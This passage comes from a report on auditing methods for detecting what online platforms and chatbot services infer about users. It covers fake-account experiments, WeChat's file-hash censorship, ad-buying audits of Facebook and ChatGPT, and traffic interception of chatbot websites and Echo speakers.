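In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* ran automated accounts on TikTok that signalled their interests only by lingering on some videos and moving quickly past others. People who pause over a sad video may not think they have told the company anything, unlike people who type "depression" into a search box. This experiment therefore comes closer to inference in this report's sense than one in which the accounts fill in a form. But a feed that fills with sad videos shows only that the system has predicted what will hold the user's attention, which it could do without representing anything about the user's mental health.

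More recent work has asked whether TikTok uses such predictions to advertise to children. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, forbids platforms to show ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested compliance with three pairs of fake accounts. Each pair consisted of a simulated minor and a simulated adult with the same interests, gender and location. Over ten days the researchers collected 7,095 videos, and AI models that can interpret images and text classified 1,346 of them as advertising of one of three kinds:

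- formal ads, which someone pays TikTok to distribute
- disclosed ads, in which a creator labels a paid partnership or a promotion of the creator's own products
- undisclosed ads, which have the same commercial purpose but no label

The researchers measured profiling by checking whether each ad's topic matched the interest assigned to the account. The simulated minors saw fewer formal ads than the adults, and the ones they saw showed no sign of profiling. The disclosed and undisclosed ads shown to minors did match their interests, and this profiling was five to eight times as strong as in the formal ads shown to adults. It was strongest for undisclosed ads. All of this may be lawful, because the Act counts something as an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it.

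The videos other than formal ads show that TikTok's recommendation system was responding to the interests of the minors' accounts. An auditor who had looked only at formal ads would have found no profiling of minors and might have concluded that TikTok had no profile of them. A null result for one output is therefore weak evidence about other outputs, even those on the same screen.

The audit used only six accounts, which is a very small sample however many videos they watched. A test that compares minors with adults by swapping the labels within each of the three pairs has only eight possible arrangements, so its one-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.125. The finding depends on the large number of videos, which are not independent observations. The audit also concerned interests, most of which are not sensitive traits, and it did not test whether TikTok can recognise a child who claims to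 be an adult.

### Files that WeChat blocked for someone else

All of these audits looked for changes in what the account itself received, so they would miss an analysis that doesn't affect what the analysed person sees. Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* describes experiments from late 2019 and early 2020 that detected such an analysis on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app owned by Tencent. WeChat censors political content for accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers. Accounts registered elsewhere could exchange the same content freely, and researchers had seen no evidence that WeChat was examining it.

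Earlier work had found that WeChat censored files using a list of those it had already judged sensitive, because analysing an image takes time. The list held each file's hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents that identifies it. When someone sent a file to a China-registered account, WeChat calculated the hash and blocked the file immediately if the hash was on the list. If a file was new, WeChat usually delivered it, analysed it afterwards and added its hash to the list if it was sensitive.

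Citizen Lab used the list to find out what happened to files that never went near a Chinese account. The test for documents had four steps:

1. Make a sensitive file that nobody has ever sent on WeChat. The researchers took a document naming Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and added 64 random characters. The document was still recognisably sensitive but had a new hash.
2. Send it in a group chat whose three members all have accounts registered to Canadian phone numbers. The file arrives normally.
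3. Send the same file in a second group chat, which includes an account registered in mainland China.
4. See whether WeChat blocks the file immediately. If it does, the hash was already on the list, and it can only have got there because WeChat analysed the file in the first chat.

Each file could serve for only one test, because sending it to the Chinese account would itself put the hash on the list.

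By the time of the experiment, WeChat could sometimes recognise a sensitive image at once, even if it was new. The researchers therefore ran a control test by sending new images straight to the second chat. The images were copies of a cartoon about the late Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo, with random data added after the end of the picture, which did not change how it looked.

| Sent first in the chat with no Chinese account | Sent next in the chat with a Chinese account | Blocked immediately |
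|---|---|---|
| Sensitive document | Same document | 3 of 3 |
| Nothing | New sensitive document | 0 of at least 100 |
| Sensitive image | Same image | 60 of 60 |
| Nothing | New sensitive image | 49 of 60 |
| Sensitive image | Harmless image with the same hash | 20 of 20 |
| Nothing | Harmless image | 0 of 20 |
| Sensitive document, then recalled by the sender | Same document, an hour later | 10 of 10 |

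For the images, Citizen Lab calculated a p-value of 0.00078 with a chi-squared test, which is unreliable if the images were not independent. The experiment with harmless images avoids this problem. WeChat used MD5 hashes, which have a known flaw that lets someone construct two different images with the same hash. The researchers sent the sensitive image of each pair among the Canadian accounts and the harmless one to the Chinese account. WeChat blocked all twenty harmless images, though it had blocked none in the control test. Nothing in those images would interest a censor, so the only plausible explanation is that WeChat had analysed the sensitive images with the same hashes in the Canadian accounts' chat.

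In the last test, the sender used WeChat's recall feature, which lets users withdraw a message within two minutes of sending it. An hour later, the hash was still on the list. The result was the same for a sender with a Belgian phone number, even though WeChat's support pages advised European users to remove personal information from messages by recalling them.

These few experiments establish more of the five claims than any of the ad studies. WeChat collected the files, analysed them, stored the result and used it against other people. Citizen Lab also read WeChat's policies for users in and outside China and found that neither set made this clear. Tencent did not answer its questions. However, the experiments show only that WeChat inferred that files were sensitive. Citizen Lab could not determine whether WeChat linked the hashes to the accounts that had sent the files, so the experiments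 do not show that it classed any sender as a dissident.

The second chat made the analysis visible. When an inference changes nothing for the person it concerns, investigators can sometimes detect it by watching what the system shows someone else. At the imagined chatbot company, the user who mentions morning sickness might see no change, while an account on the same home internet connection starts to get offers for prams. An investigator who controls both accounts could randomise the messages sent from the first and measure what the second receives.

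Such a channel has to exist, and investigators have to know about it. Citizen Lab could design its tests only because earlier research had uncovered the list of hashes. Even then, the tests could detect only analysis that ended in censorship. They could not have revealed whether WeChat also hashed files that it had no current reason to block.

### The first ads in ChatGPT

ChatGPT began carrying ads in 2026, and researchers soon applied the same method to it. In August 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which they describe as the first empirical study of ads in the public interface of a language model. They created 91 accounts, based on neighbourhood demographics, to represent users with different incomes and racial or ethnic backgrounds. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*,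 the accounts used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations, and the researchers collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about 2.8 ads per hundred conversations.

Accounts that represented poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds ratio was 0.98 for each additional 1,000 dollars of median household income. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so this ratio means that each extra 1,000 dollars multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98. A 2 per cent drop looks trivial, but it compounds. Over a difference of 50,000 dollars, the odds fall to

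0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

of their original value. If an account representing a poor neighbourhood saw an ad in 4 per cent of its conversations, an account representing a neighbourhood 50,000 dollars richer would see one in about 1.5 per cent. The estimate is sensitive to rounding. A true ratio of 0.975 would give 0.28 over the same range, and one of 0.985 would give 0.47.

The study found no statistically significant relationship between race and ads, but the researchers caution that their sample was too small to settle the question. Race differed between accounts, and the study had only 91 accounts to divide among the groups.

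The income result does not show that ChatGPT inferred anyone's income. The study used the median income of a neighbourhood, so an ad system that responded to location would produce the same pattern without estimating the user's finances. Advertisers might also have targeted some areas and avoided others. Communicate Online also mentions that the simulated accounts may have had different kinds of conversations. This would be enough to change the ads, because OpenAI says that when several advertisers compete, it first shows the ad most relevant to the chat. Pogorelec reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) that the system uses the topic of the current conversation and ignores past chats and memories. If that description is accurate, the topic or the location is a more likely explanation than a stored estimate of income.

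An investigator could separate these explanations by keeping the current conversation the same and varying location independently of other signs of wealth, as in the test of the lender. Those signs, such as a mention of a private school or a payday loan, would have to come up in an earlier conversation, because mentioning them in the current one would change its topic. Any effect they had would contradict the claim that past chats play no part.

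Advertisers can also upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers and direct ads at the ChatGPT users who match, as the news site 404 Media found by placing its own ads. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), OpenAI requires at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can use a list to include people. A lender could upload a list of its customers with poor credit to direct ads at poorer people, without OpenAI estimating anything about them. Such lists are unlikely to explain the results of the August study, because a newly invented person would not normally be on one. For the same reason, an audit with fake accounts would miss whatever effect the lists have on real users.

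### How realistic the accounts need to be

The method's main weakness, of which customer lists are one example, is that fake accounts do not closely resemble those of real people. Real users have years of purchases, several interests at once and friends whose data also reach the platform. Morosini and colleagues list the difficulty of building representative samples among the main problems of black-box audits. The errors can go in either direction. A program that watches only videos about one subject gives a much stronger signal than a person would, which exaggerates the response. An account with no history outside the platform lacks data that the system might normally combine with its behaviour, so the audit may find nothing where the system would profile a real user in detail.

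Fake accounts let investigators control the inputs. Investigators know exactly what each account did and can repeat the experiment with one change. They cannot do the same with real volunteers, who can't be randomly assigned to be poor, for example.

How realistic a fake account must be depends on the claim it is used to support. An artificial account is usually enough to show that a system can respond to a signal, because the response itself is real. Datta and colleagues made only claims of this kind, and explicitly did not say that the differences they found were typical of what users experience. In the WeChat experiments, realism hardly mattered, because the censorship acted on the file regardless of who sent it.

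The realism of fake accounts matters a great deal for claims about how often something happens or how large the effect is. The odds ratio of 0.98 comes from 91 invented people and a fixed set of prompts, and the effect among ChatGPT's actual users could be larger, smaller or zero. Null results need the most caution. When fake accounts of different races get similar ads, the system may not use race, or the accounts may never have given it the data it normally uses to infer race. Accounts run by AI agents may behave more like people, but they still lack the records that other companies hold about a real person.

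## What does buying ads reveal about a platform's profiles?

An investigator who buys ads does not have to create fake users, because the platform shows the ads to real people whose histories it already holds. Advertisers also see things that users don't. To make money from its profiles, a platform must let advertisers select the groups it has inferred, or at least reach them, and it usually reports how the ads performed.

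Google's advertising tools, for example, label users male, female or unknown, based on users' own settings or their browsing behaviour (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026, *Into the Unknown*). Advertisers can target the male or female group, and Google's reports break down the audience by label. Because Google offers these labels to its customers, outsiders don't need a permutation test to show that it infers gender.

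An advertiser targets an ad by choosing an eligible audience, such as women aged 25 to 40 in Ohio. The platform then chooses who in that audience sees the ad, a step called ad delivery. If the imagined chatbot company offered advertisers a category called "expecting parents", the category would show that the company had sorted its users by pregnancy. If there were no such category, but an ad for prams aimed at all adults still went mostly to pregnant users, the company's delivery system would be responding to something connected with pregnancy, though its database might not label anyone as pregnant.

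### Categories that advertisers can select

Facebook assigns its users "ad preferences", which are interests that advertisers can select. In 2018 Cabañas and colleagues measured how many of these related to sensitive traits, in *Unveiling and Quantifying Facebook Exploitation of Sensitive Personal Data for Advertising Purposes*. They started with more than 5.5 million preferences that Facebook had assigned to about 4,500 users of a browser extension, so they knew the labels had been applied to real people. Language-processing software and twelve panellists then picked out the preferences that could reveal ethnicity, politics, religion, health or sexual orientation, such as "Communism" and "Homosexuality". The researchers used the audience sizes that Facebook quotes to advertisers to estimate how many people had at least one of these sensitive preferences. They needed an advertiser's account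 but did not have to run an ad.

Researchers estimated that Facebook had given a potentially sensitive label to 73 per cent of its users in the EU, equivalent to 40 per cent of the EU's population, before the GDPR took effect. A follow-up, *Does Facebook Use Sensitive Data for Advertising Purposes?* (2019), put the figure at 67 per cent of users worldwide and found that the GDPR had made a negligible difference within the EU.

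The labels are direct evidence that Facebook stored conclusions about people and offered them for use. The 73 per cent figure is less striking than it looks, because users in the sample had about 1,200 labels each on average, and it would be surprising if most of them had none that a panel considered sensitive. A label also records an interest rather than a trait, so a historian might well get "Communism" without being a communist. Under the European case law described earlier, a mistaken label can still count as sensitive data.

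An advertiser can also use a category to learn about one person by narrowing the rest of the audience enough. Korolova (2010) demonstrated this on Facebook in *Privacy violations using microtargeted ads*. She chose a friend who had restricted her sexual orientation to "friends only", according to Gawker's *How Facebook's Targeted Ads Revealed One User's Sexuality*. Korolova entered the friend's public details, including age, location, education and interests, as targeting criteria so that the ad would match hardly anyone else. She could then run two ads that differed only in the private attribute. If the ad aimed at women interested in women got views and the one aimed at women interested in men got none, the friend belonged to the first group.

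The friend in the 2010 experiment had entered her sexual orientation herself, so the experiment exposed a stored fact rather than an inference. The same technique would work for any inferred attribute that advertisers could select. Korolova reported the attack to Facebook on 13 July 2010, and a week later the company made it harder. In 2018 Faizullabhoy and Korolova showed that advertisers could still reach a single chosen individual.

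Venkatadri, Mislove and Gummadi used this weakness to benefit users in 2018 with "Treads", short for transparency-enhancing ads. People who want to know what a platform has on file about them join an audience run by an organization such as a non-profit. For each attribute in the platform's menu, the organization buys an ad that names the attribute, such as a particular income bracket, and aims it at the members the platform lists as having it. Members learn about their own profiles, while the organization learns only how many people saw each ad.

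Receiving a Tread is good evidence that the platform has stored the label for that person, but not receiving one proves little, since the ad may have lost its auctions to other advertisers or the person may not have opened the app. The organiser can reduce this uncertainty by also sending every member an ad that targets no attribute, to see which members can be reached. Treads can't reveal an inference that the platform doesn't let advertisers target.

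In the EU, the targeting options a platform offers can be grounds for a complaint, because the Digital Services Act forbids ads based on profiling with the special categories of data that Article 9 of the GDPR protects. In February 2024 European Digital Rights, Global Witness and two other groups complained that LinkedIn let advertisers select people by their membership of LinkedIn groups, which could reveal politics or religion. LinkedIn withdrew the option in Europe that June. In July 2025 AI Forensics and other organisations filed a complaint about X. They had searched the public ad archive that the Act requires X to keep, and found that advertisers had used keywords connected with political opinions, sexual orientation, religion and health. Neither platform had to infer the trait, since people join LinkedIn groups themselves and X may only have matched words. The advertiser makes the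 inference, for example that a member of a certain group probably votes a certain way.

### How a list of voters reveals delivery by race

Delivery is harder to study because the platform makes the choice and reports only totals. Meta, which owns Facebook, neither lets advertisers target by race nor tells them the race of the people who saw an ad. It does report where those people were. Ali, Sapieżyński and colleagues used this to build audiences in which location stands in for race. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied the design to colleges in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. It works as follows:

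1. Obtain a voter register that records race. North Carolina publishes one.
2. Divide the media markets, the regions in Meta's reports, into two groups. One includes Raleigh and the other includes Charlotte.
3. Build a list of 15,000 Black voters from the Raleigh group and 15,000 white voters from the Charlotte group, and upload it to Meta, which matches the names and addresses to accounts.
4. Run two ads to this audience at the same time, with the same budget and settings.
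5. Read the regional report. Anyone who saw the ad in Raleigh must be one of the Black voters, and anyone who saw it in Charlotte must be one of the white voters. Ignore views from elsewhere, since the viewer may be a traveller from either group.
6. Repeat the experiment with a flipped audience of white voters from the Raleigh group and Black voters from the Charlotte group.

Suppose an investigator runs an ad for a for-profit college beside one for a public college, and each reaches 1,000 people.

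| Ad | Seen in Raleigh group (Black voters) | Seen in Charlotte group (white voters) | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit college | 560 | 440 | 56% |
| Public college | 500 | 500 | 50% |

The measure of skew is the difference between the two shares:

D = 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06

To test whether chance could explain it, the researchers divide D by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. With both ads combined, the Black share is 0.53, so the standard error is

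√(0.53 × 0.47 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 0.022

The ratio is about 2.7. Anything above 1.64 is significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test.

Only a difference in Black share between the two ads counts as skew, so neither ad has to reach equal numbers of Black and white voters. If many white voters were offline that day, both ads might have a Black share of 60 per cent, and D would be zero.

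The flipped audience helps separate the effect of location from that of race. People around Raleigh may like the for-profit college more, whatever their race. In that case, 56 per cent of the ad's views would again come from Raleigh, but those viewers would now be white, so D would be −0.06. If delivery follows race instead, D stays at +0.06. Both may matter. If the first audience gives 0.08 and the flipped one 0.04, and the two effects add, then race accounts for the average, 0.06, and location for the remaining 0.02 of the first audience's result.

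### Job ads and college ads

The choice of ads matters as much as the choice of audience. An ad for a surgeon's job and an ad for a cleaner's job might reach different people because the jobs require different qualifications. So in their 2021 audit of job ads, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann paired jobs that required the same qualifications at employers whose workforces differed by gender. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more were women. Facebook's ad delivery was skewed by gender in the same direction as the employers' existing workforces. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

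In the education study, the equivalent difference was that Black students make up 25 per cent of enrolment at for-profit colleges in the United States and 14 per cent at public ones. The researchers chose three pairs of colleges with online degrees and fairly open admissions. One pair was Strayer University, where 79 per cent of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7 per cent are. The ads showed no faces, and their headlines differed only in the college's name. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of 50 dollars.

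In all six experiments (three pairs with two audiences each), Meta showed the for-profit college's ad to a larger share of Black users, and the difference was significant in five. The skew grew when the researchers replaced the neutral ads with ones the colleges had actually used, which showed students' faces. For one audience in the Strayer pair, D was 0.07 with the neutral ads and 0.11 in a corresponding experiment with the real ones. The researchers also advertised three universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Black users made up 52 per cent of the people who saw the ad for one of these, DeVry University, compared with 44 per cent for Colorado State.

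Imana and colleagues acknowledge that the significance test assumes the people who saw an ad are independent of one another. This assumption is doubtful here, as it is for ads shown to a single browser. Meta's system may learn from the first few clicks, so a chance run of early clicks by Black users could skew delivery for the rest of the day. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence. If each experiment were equally likely to go either way, all six would favour the predicted direction one time in 64. But the experiments used only three pairs of colleges, too few to estimate the skew for for-profit colleges in general.

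### A learned association or a stored label?

An ad might reach more people of one race simply because more of them are online or because other advertisers are bidding less for their attention. Corpus and Koenecke cite earlier research in which ads for science and engineering jobs reached fewer women because women cost more to reach. Paired ads largely rule out such explanations because both ads run at the same time and compete in the same market.

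They do not rule out a real difference in interest. The colleges in a pair have different names and reputations, and Black users may be more likely to click on an ad for a college that has advertised to Black communities for years. Meta's system looks for exactly this kind of difference. When several ads compete for a place on someone's screen, it scores each one by a formula that Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) set out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*:

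total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate predicts how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The system learns to make this prediction from past behaviour, including that of similar users. If people with a certain pattern of activity have clicked on ads for Strayer, others with the same pattern get a higher estimated rate. If the pattern is more common among Black users, the system shows them the ad more often, and it needs no field for race to do so. Skewed delivery therefore shows that the system has learned an association with race, possibly through a proxy, but not that Meta has stored anyone's race.

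The goal an advertiser chooses can affect who sees its ads. Corpus and Koenecke analysed 31 weeks of Google ads from 2024 in which a US state agency promoted a website for small businesses. Two of the campaigns had the same settings except for their goal. Among users with a gender label, the audience was 55.0 per cent male for the campaign set to maximise clicks and 48.6 per cent male for the one set to maximise further clicks within the website. Men clicked on the first campaign's ads more often than women did, which might explain its skew, although the researchers could not isolate the cause.

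The ads a platform delivers can reveal a person's private traits even if the platform stores no label for them. Help Net Security's *Privacy risks sit inside the ads that fill your social media feed* describes a study of about 435,000 ad views by 891 Facebook users. The researchers had a language model summarise each ad, then guess private details about the user, such as age, education and party preference, from a sequence of summaries. Anyone who can record the ads a person receives, such as the maker of a browser extension, could try the same.

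### Meta's correction for skew

Audits of this kind had legal consequences. In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discriminatory advertising and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. The system covers housing ads, and Meta later extended it to ads for jobs and credit. For each ad, it compares each group's share of the ad's views with a baseline, the group's share of all the ad views that the eligible audience received in the past thirty days. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

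variance = ½ × Σ |baseline share − actual share|

If men and women each have a baseline share of 50 per cent, and men get 40 per cent of the ad's views and women 60 per cent, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10 per cent. One view in ten would have to move from women to men to match the baseline. When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users. Under the settlement, the variance by race must be below 10 per cent for 81 per cent of housing ads with at least a thousand views.

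To calculate that variance, Meta has to know or guess its users' race, which it estimates from surname and postcode. To remedy an unlabelled association, Meta therefore began inferring the sensitive trait explicitly, and in this case it disclosed this.

The component that adjusts the bids receives the ad's latest variance and a list of numbers summarising the person who might see the ad, but not those estimates for individual users. It can steer an ad towards an underserved racial group only if the list contains information that correlates with race. It is therefore a working example of a model that represents a trait, or something close to it, without a label.

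Imana and colleagues tested the correction in 2025 by buying the same ads with and without it. The correction reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people saw the ad for the same money. Because the settlement counts views rather than people, Meta could meet its target by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few members of a group. It could also meet the target by showing the ad less to the favoured group without showing it more to anyone else. The researchers found that advertisers could reach more people in every group at a lower cost by dividing the budget between separate campaigns for each group.

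The official check on Meta's compliance would not have found the rise in cost, because the external reviewer receives no data on costs. Meta proposes and pays the reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent, and the reviewer recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies. Buying test ads gives outsiders evidence that depends less on the company's calculations, although Imana and colleagues still had to rely on Meta's reports of who saw the ads.

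### Buying ads in ChatGPT

In October 2026, the journalist Joseph Cox of 404 Media bought two ads in ChatGPT to find out how its targeting works, a test he describes in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number* (Cox, 2026). Both ads warned users that OpenAI hires people to read their chats. OpenAI asks advertisers for "context hints", descriptions of the conversations in which an ad would be relevant, and Cox asked for people discussing privacy, AI or current technology. According to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, the hints guide the matching but do not guarantee that an ad will appear in a given conversation. OpenAI chooses among the eligible ads in an auction that gives weight to relevance. The advertiser therefore suggests a topic, but OpenAI's system decides where the ad appears.

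Cox also found the option to upload contact lists described earlier. In an accompanying newsletter, Cox reports making the ad without using people's personal data. The test therefore showed that OpenAI offers this targeting, which the company's own instructions confirm, but not how well it works.

OpenAI replied that it usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours and that being on a list does not by itself cause an ad to appear. It also said, in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, that advertisers cannot see which individuals matched. OpenAI did not answer Cox's question about whether it scrambles raw email addresses and phone numbers when an advertiser uploads them, as Meta does.

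The minimum of 25,000 matched users blocks the simplest version of Korolova's attack. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* requires a list to meet the minimum even after the advertiser excludes other lists from it. The page mentions no similar check for location, although advertisers can restrict many campaigns to a city or postcode, according to OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads*. An investigator would have to test whether combining a large list with a small area can single out a few people.

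None of this reveals which traits OpenAI infers. The instructions describe no category for pregnancy, income or politics, so advertisers cannot select these traits, but a trait could still influence which users see an ad. If a user has personalisation on, the system can draw on past chats, memories and reactions to earlier ads, according to OpenAI's help page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*. Pogorelec's description in the previous section included only the current conversation, so these additional sources leave more possible explanations for the income pattern in *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*. Users can view the "topics" that OpenAI uses to personalise their ads, and an investigator could check that list for omissions, as the AdFisher researchers did with Google's settings page.

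OpenAI does acknowledge one kind of sensitive judgement. Its *Ad policies* (2026) rule out ads in conversations where a user discloses a sensitive health condition, serious financial hardship or certain other personal difficulties, so the system has to recognise those conversations. It could do this for each conversation separately, without recording anything about the user.

The design that exposed skew on Meta would be hard to repeat with OpenAI's ads. OpenAI's reports divide an ad's views by country, device, platform or product, but not by region, according to the documentation for its *Insights* tool. An investigator could run a separate campaign in each region, but would then set each group's budget, one of the things the experiment is supposed to leave to the platform. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published on 10 November, are another obstacle. They forbid advertisers to upload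 data about race or lists from outside suppliers, or to use the tools to infer sensitive information about anyone. These restrictions protect users from advertisers like the one Korolova imitated. They would probably also prohibit an audience of voters sorted by race, so an auditor would need OpenAI's permission or risk losing the account.

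## What does network traffic show, and what does it leave hidden?

An investigator can record what a device sends over the network, using equipment that the operator does not control. An auditor who buys ads, by contrast, relies on the platform's reports of who saw them.

### How interception works

To find out where the imagined chatbot company's website sends news of a pregnancy, an investigator could take these steps:

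1. Open an account under a name and email address that appear nowhere else, and choose a distinctive message to type. These planted strings will be easy to recognise later.
2. Route the device's traffic through a machine the investigator controls, such as a router or a proxy, which is a program that relays traffic between the device and the internet.
3. Decrypt the traffic. Before a device sends private data, it checks the server's certificate, a file that proves the server's identity. The investigator installs an extra certificate on the device, so that it accepts the proxy in the server's place. The proxy can then read each message before encrypting it again and passing it on. For a website this step is often unnecessary, because the browser can record its own requests before it encrypts them.
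4. Sort the destinations into those that belong to the operator and those that belong to third parties. Many third parties are trackers, services that receive data about users for advertising or analytics.
5. Search the data for the planted strings.

The investigator also has to search for disguised forms of the planted strings. Websites often send trackers a hash of the user's email address instead of the address itself. Because an address produces the same hash on every site, a tracker can use the hash to recognise the same person elsewhere. The investigator knows the planted address, so they can calculate its hash with each common method and search the traffic for the results.

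Some apps can block interception by accepting only certificates that their developers chose, although researchers can often disable this check by modifying the phone. Apps can also hide data by encrypting it a second time before sending it. Even when the data is readable, the domain name may not reveal everyone who receives it. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT's website sent data with fields belonging to two analytics services, Datadog and Statsig, to an address at chatgpt.com. The researchers could not see from outside whether OpenAI passed the data on.

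The main obstacle is still that outsiders can't see what happens on the operator's servers. A chatbot has to send the user's words there to work, so the upload isn't evidence of anything suspicious.

### What chatbot websites send to other companies

Jazlan and colleagues tested the websites of 20 popular chatbots. They opened a new account with each one, sent the prompt "pregnancy test near me" and recorded the traffic until the reply was complete. Seventeen chatbots shared information with at least one third party. Fifteen shared the conversation's web address or identifier. An identifier lets the recipient connect separate events to the same conversation, but does not reveal what the user wrote. If the chatbot lets anyone with the link open a chat, the address also gives access to the text.

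Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the user's prompt and parts of the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a session-recording service. Website owners use such services to replay what visitors saw and did, which on a chatbot's page includes the conversation. All three companies' privacy policies name some of the third parties that receive data but omit Clarity. This omission is evidence for the fifth claim, that the operator did not tell users, but it concerns sharing rather than inference.

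Some of the sharing happened through page titles. Claude's website put a keyword from the prompt in the page title, and a customer-support tool from Intercom collected the title. The same tool received the account holder's name and email address when the page loaded. Seven of the chatbots offered a private mode, in which Jazlan and colleagues saw no content or identity data go to any third party.

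Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no third parties. This fits Duck.ai's policy of removing users' IP addresses before forwarding their questions to AI companies. It is weaker evidence of privacy for Gemini and Meta AI, because Google and Meta run their own advertising businesses. Counting third parties can make a company that profiles users itself look better than a small one that hires outside services.

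In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) tested 25 general-purpose chatbots in May 2026, along with 17 that specialise in education, health or law. They asked the general chatbots about the weather and then, in a new conversation, about finding a dentist. On average, each prompt led to 540 outgoing requests, of which 118 went to known trackers. Four companies, Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta, received more than 70 per cent of these requests.

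Thirteen of the 25 general chatbots sent trackers the conversation's title, which the chatbot usually generates from the user's prompt, and four sent the exact prompt. Eleven of the thirteen also sent a tracker the user's email address. In eight cases, a single company received both the address and the title or prompt, so it could link the conversation to a named person. Among the specialised services, AI Lawyer sent the title and email address in the same request to both Meta and ByteDance.

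Bekos and colleagues also used a modified browser that logs every operation a page's scripts perform, so they could tell which script had read the title and which user action had triggered it. They ran this test on nine of the chatbots that had leaked titles or prompts. Six leaked as soon as the user submitted a prompt, but all nine leaked when the user went back to an earlier conversation. An investigator who stops recording after the first reply, as Jazlan and colleagues did, will therefore miss some of the sharing.

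The two studies differ on which chatbots send the user's exact words. Bekos and colleagues also tested Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, but none of these is among the four they found sending verbatim prompts. The companies may have changed their settings between the tests, or one study's search may have recognised compressed text that the other's missed. Either way, a finding about a chatbot applies only to the weeks of the test. ChatGPT and Grok were among the thirteen that sent titles, and their companies removed the trackers responsible before Bekos and colleagues finished their work. This stops the user's browser from sending titles to those trackers, but a recording of the browser's traffic cannot show whether a company's servers send anything instead.

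Both studies prove that data was collected and shared, but neither proves that anyone inferred a trait. Microsoft could hold a recording that contains "pregnancy test near me" without having classified the user as pregnant. Much of the sharing looks accidental. Bekos and colleagues found that the trackers ran the same code as on ordinary websites, where a page title might be "Men's Running Shoes". Conversation titles are the closest to inferences, because a model often writes them. If a user listed some symptoms and the chatbot titled the conversation "Signs of early pregnancy", the tracker would receive a conclusion the user had not stated. But the user could also see the title, so only the sharing would be hidden.

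### From an Echo speaker to an advertiser's bid

To show how collected data is used, an investigator has to connect the traffic to an outcome. Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022) did this for Amazon's Echo speaker in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*. They could not decrypt the speaker's traffic, so they could see which servers it contacted but not what it sent. Of 450 voice apps, which Amazon calls skills, 446 contacted Amazon and 31 contacted third parties. The traffic could establish no more than that, so the researchers looked at what advertisers would pay to reach the speaker's owner on the web.

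Researchers set up ten smart speakers, each with its own Amazon account. Nine each received fifty skills from a single category, such as fashion or religion, and a synthetic voice spoke commands to them. The tenth was the control and received no skills or commands. For each speaker, a browser logged in to that speaker's Amazon account visited websites that run their ad auctions in the browser, where researchers can read the bids.

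Installing the skills made no discernible difference to the bids. After the spoken commands, all nine accounts had higher median and mean bids than the control.

| Skills on the speaker | Median bid | Mean bid | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.030 | 0.153 | – |
| Navigation and trip planners | 0.099 | 0.255 | 0.015 |
| Connected car | 0.099 | 0.267 | 0.026 |
| Dating | 0.099 | 0.198 | 0.030 |
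| Pets and animals | 0.156 | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| Religion and spirituality | 0.120 | 0.323 | 0.030 |
| Fashion and style | 0.090 | 0.403 | 0.040 |
| Smart home | 0.071 | 0.218 | 0.225 |
| Wine and beverages | 0.065 | 0.313 | 0.225 |
| Health and fitness | 0.057 | 0.310 | 0.225 |

Bids are prices per thousand views. The p-values compare each account with the control and include a correction for testing nine categories.

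The study's best-known figure is that advertisers bid up to 30 times as much for some accounts. That figure compares the highest bids for the health and fitness account with the control's average, but the overall difference between the two accounts was not statistically significant. The medians better reflect the typical effect, which was a roughly twofold to fivefold increase.

The p-values are also based on counting each bid as a separate observation, although each category had only one account. The evidence is weaker if each account counts as one observation, because the control would have the lowest median of the ten accounts one time in ten even if the commands had no effect. The bids from before the commands strengthen the case for an effect, because the same accounts showed no such difference then.

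Iqbal and colleagues also found that the speaker with navigation skills contacted no company except Amazon, yet its account still attracted significantly higher bids from advertisers. This makes Amazon the most likely source of the information. When the researchers requested the data Amazon held on each account, the file for the fashion account listed "Fashion" and "Beauty & Personal Care" as advertising interests, so Amazon had stored inferences about that account. Amazon returned no interests for the religion account, even though advertisers were bidding more for it. The study therefore gives direct evidence that Amazon inferred shopping interests, but not that it inferred anyone's religion.

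Amazon's policies said that it collected data from Echo speakers, but the researchers found no statement that it used this data to infer interests for advertising. After they released a first version of the study, Amazon added a statement to its Alexa pages that it uses people's interactions with the speakers to target ads.

### Do phones secretly record speech?

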